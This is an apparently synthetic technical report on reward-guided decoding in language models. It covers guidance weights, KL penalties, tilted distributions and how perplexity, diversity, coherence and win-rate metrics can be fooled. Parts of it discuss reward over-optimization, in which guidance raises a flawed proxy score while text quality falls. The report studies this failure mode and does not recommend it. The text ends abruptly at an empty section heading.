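# Guidance strength, search width and the loss of fluency in guided decoding

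## How guided decoding picks the next token

Guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model as it generates text. The model, which this report calls the base model, is not retrained. At each step, a separate scoring program rates possible continuations for a property the user wants, such as a positive tone, the absence of insults or general helpfulness. The procedure then shifts the base model's probabilities towards the highly rated continuations. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), defines the approach by a guidance function, which takes the model's distribution and a control condition and returns an adjusted distribution. Users can replace the scorer or strengthen its influence by changing a setting, whereas fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights) has to start again for each new goal. Strengthening the scorer's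 influence usually improves the target score at first, but past some point it damages the text.

### Next-token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens of thousands of entries. The softmax function turns the logits u into probabilities that sum to one:

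p(token) = exp(u_token) / Σ exp(u)

The decoding procedure picks a token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the model's next-token probabilities for each token in it.

Suppose a model is continuing a restaurant review that begins "The waiter was", and only four next tokens are possible: "rude" with probability 0.50, "late" with 0.29, "friendly" with 0.20 and "delicious" with 0.01. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "rude". This can miss a very probable sentence that begins with a less probable word. Beam search reduces that risk by extending several partial texts (beams) in parallel and returning the one with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "late" 29% of the time.

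Three common adjustments reshape the distribution before the draw. Temperature divides every logit by a number t. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, so at t = 0.5 "rude" rises to 0.67 and "delicious" drops to about 0.0003. Values above 1 flatten it. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Nucleus sampling does the same with the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total.

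These adjustments exist because generated text can lose fluency even without guidance. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tested OpenAI's GPT-2 Large. Beam search with 32 beams produced a passage that kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, while sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish. They traced the gibberish to the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens together receive too much probability. The repetition came from a feedback loop in which each occurrence of a phrase made the next more likely, an effect they found for the vast majority of the phrases they tried.

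### Scoring an unfinished text

The scorer in guided decoding usually starts from a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better responses. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes the usual design as a neural network with a single numerical output, trained on pairs of responses in which annotators marked the one they preferred. Training typically follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts r to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

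The result is an imperfect proxy for human judgement. In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 112,000 training comparisons of assistant responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. The model agreed with the annotators on 74.58% of the validation pairs.

Guided decoding needs a score after every token, but the reward model learned from finished responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss on full sequences may assign arbitrary rewards to partial ones. The loss compares only complete responses, so training does not constrain the scores of incomplete ones.

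What the decoder needs is a value function. For a prompt x and a partial response y₁…y_t, it is the expected final reward if the base model writes the rest:

V(x, y₁…y_t) = E[ r(x, y) ], with the remaining tokens drawn from the base model

Suppose that, after "The waiter was late", the base model writes a complaint with reward 0.1 three times in four and a forgiving review with reward 0.9 otherwise. The value of the partial text is then 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. This value is defined as if the base model finished the text unaided, although in guided decoding the scorer also influences every later token.

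Computing this expectation exactly would mean generating a great many endings for every candidate token, so most methods train a prefix scorer, a model that estimates it from the unfinished text alone. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) cut texts with known labels, such as formal or informal, at every possible point and trained a classifier to predict the finished text's label from each fragment. This let their system prepare for a requirement several words ahead. In a test on Shakespeare's couplets, it had to end a ten-syllable line with a rhyme for "fear". With three syllables left, it produced "pretty", which left one syllable for "clear".

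The same method yields a value function. If the training target for every prefix is the reward of the finished text and the loss is squared error, the best prediction for a prefix is the average reward over its completions. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, proved that under regularity conditions this procedure converges to a stationary point of the objective that fits the value function directly, provided that the base model generated the training texts.

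Averaging can produce wrong rankings when the training texts come from elsewhere. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proves that a scorer trained on prefix comparisons may rank a prefix that can lead to the best possible response below one that cannot, because the score depends on which endings happen to appear in the data. Prefix scorers can also be less accurate on finished text. Mudgal and colleagues tested two prefix scorers on held-out HH pairs, and both scored the preferred response higher about 63% of the time, against 71% for the reward model that supplied their training signal. They suspected that noise in the training data caused the gap.

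Some methods avoid training a prefix scorer. Khanov and colleagues apply the ordinary reward model to each partial text, although its scores there may be inaccurate. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) reports that reward models remain accurate on segments that are complete in meaning, so its method scores text only at the ends of such segments. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) scores blocks of a fixed number of tokens with process reward models, which learn to rate intermediate steps.

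### KL divergence

Any guidance moves the next-token distribution away from the base model's, and the usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Writing π for the guided distribution and p for the base distribution:

KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(token) × log( π(token) / p(token) )

The divergence is the average log of the factor by which guidance multiplies a token's probability, with each token weighted by its probability under the guided distribution. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the guided and unguided distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

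Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with base probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If guidance evens them out to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. If guidance reverses them to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76 nats. If the base probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.01, evening them out gives a divergence of about 1.61 nats, roughly three times the first figure, because guidance has to raise a much less likely token to the same probability.

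Mudgal and colleagues use KL divergence from the base model as a proxy for damage to the model's other abilities, reasoning that a large departure is likely to degrade them. But KL divergence measures only how far the distribution has moved, regardless of whether the text gets better or worse.

### One guided step

A guided step has four parts. The base model computes its next-token probabilities. The decoder takes the most probable candidates, appends each to the text in turn, and obtains a score for each result. It multiplies every score by a guidance weight, λ, and adds the product to the token's log-probability:

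guided score(token) = log p(token) + λ × score(token)

Finally, the decoder picks a token, either by taking the one with the highest guided score or by applying the softmax to the guided scores and sampling. Applying the softmax is equivalent to multiplying each base probability by exp(λ × score) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Adding the weighted score to the logit instead of the log-probability gives the same distribution, because the two differ by the same constant for every token.

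In the restaurant review, suppose a prefix scorer for positive sentiment returns the scores in the second column below. The other columns give the sampling probabilities at four weights.

| Candidate | Score | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rude | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| late | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| friendly | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
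| delicious | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Average score | | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 3.22 |

At λ = 0, guidance has no effect on the base model's output. At λ = 2 and λ = 5, it works as the user intended, and "friendly" becomes the most likely word. At λ = 40, the most likely review begins "The waiter was delicious". The scorer slightly favors "delicious" because the word is common in happy restaurant reviews, even though it doesn't suit a waiter. The base model gives "friendly" 20 times the probability of "delicious", while the scorer rates "delicious" 0.1 higher. "Delicious" therefore becomes more likely than "friendly" when 0.1 × λ exceeds log 20, which is about 3, so λ must be above about 30. The average score rises throughout as λ increases.

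The divergences in the last row are for a single token. Over a whole response, the expected per-token divergences add up, so even 0.19 nats per token would come to 19 nats after a hundred tokens. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to less than 10 nats per response because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that.

In Khanov and colleagues' sampling variant, the decoder divides the whole guided score by the temperature. Their weight of 1.5 and temperature of 0.7 therefore multiply the reward by about 2.1, and the temperature also sharpens the base distribution.

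### The lineage of the method

The published methods differ mainly in the scorer and in the name of the weight. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) scored tokens with a small language model trained to write both a desired and an undesired class of text. Applying Bayes' rule to the model's two predictions gives a class probability for every token in the vocabulary at once. The decoder raises this probability to a power ω greater than 1, which is the same as adding ω times its logarithm to the token's log-probability. A year later, Yang and Klein added the log-probability from their classifier of future text with no extra weight. They noted that multiplying the classifier's logits by a constant would change the guidance strength, but chose not to because it would break the Bayesian derivation. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) replaced the class probability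 with a reward between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight β, and trained the reward model on every prefix. Khanov and colleagues applied the rule to general human preferences, with an ordinary pairwise reward model and a weight w. Mudgal and colleagues used a learned value function as the scorer and showed that the rule exactly solves an optimization problem in which the weight λ trades reward against KL divergence.

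### Two settings and three failures

The strength of guidance depends on the guidance weight and the search width, which is the number of alternatives the decoder compares at each choice. In token-by-token methods, the width is the number of candidates that reach the scorer. With a width of three, "delicious" would not have been scored in the example above. Yang and Klein use a width of 200, while Khanov and colleagues use 10 or 40. One reason to keep the width small is to save computation, since the usual kind of scorer needs a separate call for each candidate.

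Search width can also control guidance strength. In the blockwise method of Mudgal and colleagues, the base model generates K alternative blocks of several tokens, the prefix scorer rates them, and the decoder keeps the best. The rule has no λ, but raising K increases the scorer's influence. Mudgal and colleagues varied K to trace the same curve of reward against KL divergence that they traced for token-by-token guidance by varying λ.

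Setting the guidance weight or search width too high can produce three kinds of failure, one of which is incoherent text. A large weight makes improbable tokens more likely to be chosen, and these also harm the text that follows, because the base model must continue from a context unlike ordinary writing. Holtzman and colleagues observed this in unguided sampling, where the model had difficulty recovering after unlikely tokens.

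Guided decoding can also produce repetitive text, though base models repeat themselves without guidance too. In one example from Khanov and colleagues, unguided greedy decoding three times produced a question about how many strings of Christmas lights to connect, while guided decoding gave a usable plan. But a scorer that favours a phrase can also make repetition worse, by adding to the phrase's probability each time it could come next.

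The remaining failure is text that scores well without being good, which is the hardest to notice because the text may be fluent. The score that guides decoding is a proxy reward for a better judgement that is harder to obtain, called the gold reward. Over-optimization means pushing the proxy up until the gold reward falls. Yang and Klein's couplet experiment shows how poorly a score can reflect quality. Their automatic checker tested lines for metre, rhyme and a proper sentence ending. Lines from guided GPT-2 passed 44% of the time, and Shakespeare's passed 45%. Yang and Klein attributed the near-tie to the narrowness of the checker and advised readers not to take the result seriously.

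## The guidance weight as the inverse of the KL penalty

Adding λ × score to each token's log-probability gives the distribution that maximizes the average score minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the base model. Doubling the guidance weight λ therefore halves the penalty per nat of divergence.

### The tilted distribution

Let p be the base model's distribution over a set of options, which can be single tokens or whole responses, and let r be the reward of each option. The problem is to find the distribution π that maximizes

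E_π[ r ] − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ p)

The factor 1/λ is the KL coefficient. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) describes this objective as central to most alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which changes the model's weights. Without the KL term, the best π would put all its probability on the option with the highest reward.

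Multiplying the objective by λ does not change which π is best. It gives λ × E_π[r] − KL(π ‖ p), and both terms fit into one sum over the options:

Σ π × log( p × exp(λr) / π )

The products p × exp(λr) do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z = Σ p × exp(λr), turns them into a probability distribution, q, and the sum becomes

log Z − KL(π ‖ q)

Z does not depend on π, so the maximum is log Z, where the divergence is zero, and only π = q reaches it:

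q = p × exp(λr) / Z

This is the tilted distribution. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) assume that fine-tuning against a reward produces the same tilt. Under that assumption, fine-tuning with a KL coefficient of 1/λ and guiding whole responses with weight λ give the same distribution.

As λ rises, the average reward under q rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under q. The average reward never falls because a variance cannot be negative, which is why it rose at every weight in the restaurant example. This holds for any scorer, including one that is wrong. The tilted distribution q also has the highest average reward of all distributions with the same KL divergence or less, because q maximizes the objective, and a distribution with more reward and no more divergence would give the objective a higher value.

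### Controlled decoding's token-level rule

Mudgal and colleagues apply this argument to one token at a time, with the value function V as the reward. They define the advantage of a guided distribution as the average value of the text after the next token, minus the value of the text before it:

A(π) = Σ π(z) × V(text + z) − V(text)

The sum runs over every candidate token z. The base model's own advantage is zero, because V(text) is already the average of V(text + z) under the base model, so A measures only the improvement that guidance brings. With D(π) as the KL divergence between the guided and base distributions for that token, the objective is

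J(π) = λ × A(π) − D(π)

Mudgal and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2.1 that the objective has a single solution:

π(z) ∝ p(z) × exp( λ × V(text + z) )

The proof follows the derivation above. V(text) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

At λ = 0 the solution is the base model itself, with zero advantage and zero divergence. As λ grows without limit, the KL term stops mattering and all the probability moves to the token with the highest value, however low its base probability. The softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so the highest-value token can be any token the decoder hasn't already removed. Tokens that tie for the highest value share the probability in proportion to their base probabilities. The divergence levels off at −log p, where p is the base probability of the highest-value token. This limit is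 4.6 nats when p is 1% and 13.8 nats when p is one in a million.

### A rare token with a wrong score

Suppose the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The correct score for all three is 0, but the scorer wrongly gives the last one a score of 1.

| λ | First token (score 0) | Second token (score 0) | Third token (score 1) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
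| 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 2.09 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 4.32 |

At λ = 5, the third token's weight is 0.01 × exp(5), or about 1.48. The other two keep their weights of 0.70 and 0.29, so the total is 2.47 and the third token's share is 0.60. That is 60 times its base probability, which adds 0.60 × log 60 = 2.46 nats to the KL divergence. The other two tokens' probabilities each fall by a factor of 2.47, to a combined 0.40, which subtracts 0.40 × log 2.47 = 0.36 nats. The KL divergence is therefore about 2.1 nats for a single token, a fifth of the 10 nats that Mudgal and colleagues allowed for a whole response.

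The third token's probability rises abruptly with λ, from 0.17 at λ = 3 to 0.36 at λ = 4 and 0.60 at λ = 5. It exceeds the other two tokens' combined probability once exp(λ) passes 99, at λ ≈ 4.6.

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse the same situation for fine-tuned models and whole outputs. In their simplified model, the base model produces a bad output with probability ε, and a cheap scorer rates bad outputs higher than good ones by a margin γ. Bad outputs make up at least half of what the tilted model produces once the weight reaches

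(1/γ) × log( (1 − ε) / ε )

With γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this threshold is again 4.6. Rarity gives little protection because the threshold depends on its logarithm. Making the bad output ten times rarer raises the threshold only to 6.9, whereas doubling the scorer's margin of error halves the threshold. Such a scorer also looks accurate on ordinary text. If bad outputs deserve a reward of −1 and the scorer gives them 1, its mean squared error on the base model's own samples is 0.04.

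### Units and symbols

A guidance weight can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the reward. If the scorer in the example ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, λ = 0.05 would have the same effect as λ = 5 does now. Adding a constant to every score does not change the guided distribution.

Mudgal and colleagues use several rewards, and the same λ has a different effect with each. One reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's length to 1,024 tokens. Tilting whole responses by this reward multiplies each response's probability by that ratio to the power λ, so at λ = 1 the multiplier is twice as large for a response twice as long. Another reward is the log-probability that a classifier assigns to a response being helpful and harmless. At λ = 1, tilting by this reward multiplies the response's probability by the classifier's probability.

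λ has its most natural scale when a classifier supplies the reward. *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (Chang, Cohen and Sung, 2023) treats classifier guidance as the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence, with the log-probability of the desired property as the reward. The solution multiplies the base probability by the classifier's probability raised to the power λ. At λ = 1, this is Bayes' rule and gives the base model's distribution conditioned on the finished text having the property. Any larger weight overcounts the classifier's evidence.

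*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses yet another scale. Its token-level score is the log of the ratio of a token's probability under a small fine-tuned model to its probability under the same model before tuning. A weight of 1 transfers the small model's shift to the large model, and a weight of 2 doubles it in log-probability. The weights tested range from 0.25 to 2. Comparing them with weights from another paper is not meaningful without knowing how widely the scores vary, so comparisons between methods usually plot reward against KL divergence instead.

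The notation can also mislead, because papers use β both for λ and for its inverse. Dandapanthula and colleagues multiply the reward by β, so their β is λ, as it is in Deng and Raffel's reward-augmented decoding. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, multiply the KL divergence by β, so their β is 1/λ. In the three-token example, β = 5 gives the wrongly scored token a probability of 0.60 under the first convention and 0.012 under the second. Liu and colleagues use both conventions in one paper, with β as the guidance strength in their decoding rule and as the KL coefficient in the loss that trains the small model.

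The meaning of λ also varies between papers. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) uses λ for the exponent on the base probability, which is the inverse of the temperature, and μ for the multiplier on the value. A reader can quickly check any paper's convention by seeing whether raising the parameter moves the output away from the base model or back towards it.

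### Expected reward and soft value

Theorem 2.1 is exact for its own objective, but that objective covers only the next token. The value V leaves out the effect of guidance on later tokens. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is more restrictive than the one behind RLHF, which tilts whole responses:

q(response) ∝ p(response) × exp( λ × r(response) )

To find the next-token rule that produces this distribution, add up the tilted probabilities of all responses that begin with the current text and a candidate token z. The base probability of z is a common factor, which leaves

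q(z) ∝ p(z) × E[ exp(λr) ]

where the expectation runs over the endings that the base model would write after z. Rohatgi and colleagues show that sampling one token after another by this rule reproduces the tilted distribution over whole responses exactly. The rule takes the familiar form p(z) × exp(λ × score) if the score is the soft value:

soft value = (1/λ) × log E[ exp(λr) ]

The token-level rule uses the plain average, E[r], in its place.

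Suppose a decoder must choose between two tokens that are equally likely under the base model. After the "safe" token, the finished text always earns a reward of 0.5. After the "risky" token, the base model's next choice leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both tokens have an expected reward of 0.5, so the token-level rule keeps them equally likely at every λ. The soft value of the safe token is also 0.5, but the soft value of the risky token depends on λ.

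| λ | Soft value of the risky token | Its probability, tilting whole responses | Its probability, weighting by expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Unlike the expected reward without guidance, the soft value accounts for the guidance applied after the risky token. At λ = 4, that guidance raises the chance of the good ending from 0.50 to 0.98. The shift has a KL divergence of 0.60 nats, which at a weight of 1/4 per nat gives a penalty of 0.15. The soft value is the expected reward under guidance minus this penalty: 0.98 − 0.15 = 0.83.

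*W2S-AlignTree* (2025) and other work on decoding express the same idea as a recursion. In *W2S-AlignTree*, which writes β for 1/λ, the soft value of a text is 1/λ times the log of the average of exp(λ × soft value) over its possible next tokens. The ordinary value function follows the same recursion with a plain average.

The two rules measure drift in the same way. As *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) points out, an undiscounted KL penalty at every step is equivalent to one KL penalty on the whole sequence. The rules differ in which tokens' divergence they count against the current token. In an analysis of training objectives, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a sequence-level penalty counts the divergence of all later tokens against each token, while a token-level penalty counts only the token's own.

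For small λ the rules agree. Papagiannis and colleagues expand the soft value at a temperature of 1 as

soft value ≈ E[r] + (λ/2) × Var(r)

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward over the base model's endings. The second term fades as λ approaches zero, leaving the expected reward. At λ = 0.5 it adds 0.06 to the risky token, too little to change the choice noticeably. As λ grows, the approximation fails and the soft value approaches the best reward that any ending can reach, which is 1 for the risky token, while the expected reward stays at 0.5. The gap depends on λ multiplied by the spread of the rewards, so a scorer with a wide range makes the rules part at a lower weight.

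Tilting whole responses makes the log-ratios between the guided and base probabilities of a response's tokens add up to λr − log Z, a standard result restated in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026). Two responses to the same prompt with the same reward therefore get the same total boost. Weighting by expected reward does not guarantee this, because the total then also depends on the values of the partial texts along the way.

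Decoders still use the expected reward, mainly because it is easier to obtain. A prefix scorer can learn the soft value instead, by predicting exp(λr) from the partial text, but it then works for only one λ, while a scorer for the expected reward works at any weight. Exponential targets also make training harder. At λ = 8, the target for an ending with reward 1 is almost 3,000 times the target for one with reward 0, so a few rare endings dominate the fit.

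The exact rule is riskier than the token-level rule when the scorer is wrong. If the risky token's high reward is a scoring mistake, tilting whole responses at λ = 4 produces the overrated text 78% of the time, against 49% for the token-level rule. Tilting whole responses is better at maximizing the proxy reward, so it more often produces text that the proxy overrates.

### What the KL penalty limits

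The penalty rules out drift that does not raise the score. The tilted distribution does at least as well on the objective as the base model, which has zero divergence, so

KL(q ‖ p) ≤ λ × (gain in average reward)

Each nat of KL divergence must bring an average gain in score of at least 1/λ. At λ = 5 that minimum is 0.2 per nat, and the three-token example exceeds it, gaining 0.59 for 2.09 nats, or about 0.28 per nat. If a scorer gives every candidate the same score, guidance has no effect at any weight.

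But the gain is in the proxy reward, and the divergence is an average over everything the guided model might write, so it can stay low while individual texts fail. Suppose that, at every position, guidance raises a nonsensical token from a base probability of one in a million to 1%. This adds only 0.08 nats per token to the divergence, or about 8 nats over a 100-token response, which is within the 10-nat limit of Mudgal and colleagues. Yet about 63% of the responses would contain at least one nonsensical token. By contrast, if the base model gives two interchangeable synonyms a probability of 0.5 each and guidance always picks the same one, the divergence at that token is 0.69 nats, more than eight times as high, though no reader would notice the change.

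The penalty also does little to preserve variety. In the three-token example, always choosing the first token, which has a base probability of 0.70, gives a KL divergence of only 0.36 nats. Guidance can therefore remove every alternative for a small penalty wherever one token already has a high base probability. KL divergence equals the cross-entropy (the average of −log p over the tokens that guidance picks) minus the entropy of the guided distribution, and a single weight on this difference cannot control the two separately. Papagiannis and colleagues therefore set a floor on entropy to preserve diversity and a ceiling on cross-entropy to keep out implausible tokens. These limits also apply to averages over the positions in a text, so a single bad token can still appear.

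The KL divergence at each position compares the guided distribution with the base model's prediction given the text so far, including any mistakes. Once guidance has inserted a token that derails a sentence, the base model predicts a continuation of the derailed sentence, and following that prediction adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore counts the choice of the bad token but not the incoherent text that follows.

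## How reward, fluency, diversity and coherence are measured

KL divergence can miss incoherent text, so researchers also measure the finished responses. They usually report reward along with one measure each of fluency, diversity and coherence. Each of these measures gives a good score to some kind of bad text.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a reference language model to predict. For a text of m tokens it is

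perplexity = exp( −(1/m) × Σ log p_ref(token) )

where p_ref is the probability that the reference model gives each token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Researchers usually read lower values as more fluent.

Perplexity depends on the reference model and on whether that model receives the prompt. Deng and Raffel use GPT-2 XL and supply the prompt. *RangeSWA* (2026), which extends the length of text that diffusion language models can write, uses GPT-2 Large and supplies the prompt for one of its test models but not for two others. Perplexities from two papers are therefore rarely comparable.

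Repetition lowers perplexity. Suppose the reference model gives each token of a ten-token phrase a probability of 0.1 the first time and 0.9 at every repeat. The phrase alone has a perplexity of 10, and five copies in a row have 1.7. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) tested interventions on a model's internal activations and found that perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B did not agree with the paper's coherence measure. It suggested repetition as the reason, since a language model that has seen 20 copies of one token assigns a high probability to 20 more.

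Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, and that punctuation can change perplexity considerably. If guidance shortens the responses, their perplexity may rise even though the sentences are just as fluent.

*RangeSWA* pairs perplexity with two checks, the share of repeated four-word sequences and the unigram entropy. The entropy is −Σ f log f, where f is each word's share of the text, and it is low when a few words make up most of the text. For one of the test models, a result with an entropy below 5 cannot count as the best in a comparison, however low its perplexity.

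### Diversity

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words or tokens) in a text, divided by the total number of n-grams. Deng and Raffel report it for n = 2 and n = 3. Khanov and colleagues multiply three such ratios into one diversity score:

diversity = Π (different n-grams / all n-grams), for n = 2, 3 and 4

The score is 1 if no pair of adjacent words occurs twice. A repeated four-word phrase lowers all three ratios, because it also contains two repeated trigrams and three repeated bigrams. The table applies the formula to three texts of 14 words. The first is a loop: "the food was good and the food was good and the food was good". The second is an ordinary sentence: "the waiter was late and the food was cold but the waiter was friendly". The third is the second with its words scrambled: "was cold the friendly was food but waiter the late and was the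 waiter".

| Text | Different bigrams | Different trigrams | Different 4-grams | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 5 of 13 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 11 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary sentence | 11 of 13 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 11 | 0.78 |
| Scrambled sentence | 13 of 13 | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | 1.00 |

The ordinary sentence gets a higher diversity score than the loop, but the scrambled sentence scores highest. If a high guidance weight makes the decoder pick improbable words, the diversity score can therefore rise as the text becomes incoherent. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, notes that researchers rarely use diversity measures alone, because greater variety can mean lower quality.

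N-gram ratios also fall with length, since a longer text has more chances to reuse a phrase. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) sampled 2,000 sentences at each of several lengths, both from film subtitles and from an artificial distribution of words, and the scores dropped sharply with length in both. A three-word response gets a perfect score unless it repeats a word. A scorer that favours short answers can therefore improve the diversity score without making the writing more varied.

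One remedy is to cut all responses to the same number of tokens before scoring. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) instead ranks each response against others of the same length. It groups 800,000 stories from two language models by word count, divides the diversity scores at each length into ten equal bands, and reports which band a new story falls into.

Some papers compute the ratio over all responses together. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) divides the number of different n-grams in the whole set of samples by the total number of n-grams, and *Adaptive Blockwise Search* does the same with bigrams. The per-response ratio detects only repetition within a response, so if a guided model gives the same well-written answer to ten prompts, each answer scores high, while the pooled ratio is only a tenth as large. But the pooled ratio also falls as the set grows, because common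 pairs such as "of the" recur, so it is only comparable between sets with the same number and length of responses.

### Coherence

Coherence scores use sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to a sentence so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Khanov and colleagues compare the prompt with the response, using an embedding model called SimCSE:

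coherence = cos( e(prompt), e(response) )

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* compares each sentence of the response with the next one and averages the results. For a response of m sentences with embeddings s₁…s_m, this is

coherence = (1/(m − 1)) × Σ cos( s_i, s_{i+1} )

The first version measures whether the response stays on the prompt's topic, so copying the prompt word for word earns a perfect 1. A good answer usually scores lower because it adds something not in the prompt. The second version gives a perfect 1 to a response that repeats one sentence, and it is undefined for a one-sentence response. Neither formula measures whether the sentences are true or follow from one another.

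One measure can also improve while others get worse. In a harmlessness test with the model DeepSeek-7B, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* reports that its method lowered perplexity from 37.83 for unguided text to 10.65, but also lowered diversity from 0.74 to 0.70 and adjacent-sentence coherence from 0.35 to 0.32. The drop in perplexity suggests a large gain in fluency, but the lower diversity means that some of that gain may come from repeated wording.

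### KL divergence of a response

Token-by-token methods already compute each token's guided probability π and base probability p, so researchers can estimate the KL divergence of a whole response by generating many responses, summing log(π/p) over the tokens of each, and averaging the sums.

With greedy selection, the guided distribution π puts all its probability on one token, so each step adds −log p of that token to the KL divergence, where p is its probability under the base model. The total is the length of the response times the log of its perplexity under the base model. Even unguided greedy decoding therefore has a large KL divergence from the base model's sampling distribution. Search methods that draw K candidates and keep the best one have no explicit π, but their divergence can be bounded. A candidate can be chosen only if it is among the K draws, so its probability is at most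 K times its base probability, and the divergence is at most log K, which is 3.4 nats per choice for K = 30.

### Reward, win rate and judges

Average reward is the mean score that a reward model gives the responses. Khanov and colleagues compute it with the same reward model that guides the decoding. A higher average is then weak evidence of better quality, since guidance raises it even when the reward model is wrong.

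Win rate is the share of prompts on which the guided response beats a response from a baseline:

win rate = P( score(guided response) > score(baseline response) )

A win rate is uninformative when the guiding reward also does the scoring. Best-of-N sampling draws N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the baseline is one more draw from the same model, all N + 1 responses are equally likely to score highest, so best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1), ignoring ties. With N = 30 that is 97%, and a scorer that assigned random numbers would produce the same figure. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge instead, and best-of-30 won 62% to 77% of comparisons on the HH-RLHF prompts, depending on the base model.

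*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-1,024 sampling with a method that searches over small changes to the output of the base model's penultimate layer. UltraRM and Eurus, two reward models, guided the search in separate runs, but UltraRM graded the final responses in both. Across six combinations of dataset and base model, the method beat best-of-N by an average of 0.53 points when UltraRM also guided the search and 0.20 points when Eurus did. The difference may be due to using the same reward model for guiding and grading, although Eurus may also be a harder score for the method to improve.

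A separate grader can also cause problems. Deng and Raffel measured toxicity with the Perspective API, an online service that rates text, and sentiment with a classifier that played no part in their decoding. They note that two baselines, PPO and Quark, had an advantage on the sentiment test because they were trained using that classifier. The Perspective API also changes over time, so they rescored the outputs of the other toxicity baselines in May and June 2023 instead of copying older figures.

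Many papers now use a language model to judge responses. Khanov and colleagues sampled 300 prompts and, for each, asked GPT-4 to score two responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy and insightfulness. They cite earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluations more than 80% of the time. Their headline figure of 64.33% is the share of prompts on which their method won or tied.

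Counting ties as wins can hide a lack of difference between methods. Kanai and colleagues, who report draws separately, compared their method with best-of-N on HH-RLHF, using Vicuna-7B as the base model. GPT-4 preferred each method in 25% of pairs and judged the other half a draw. Under a "win or tie" count, each would have scored 75% against the other. Kanai and colleagues' method still had a higher average reward, at −2.86 against −3.08 for best-of-N.

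### How well the measures match human ratings

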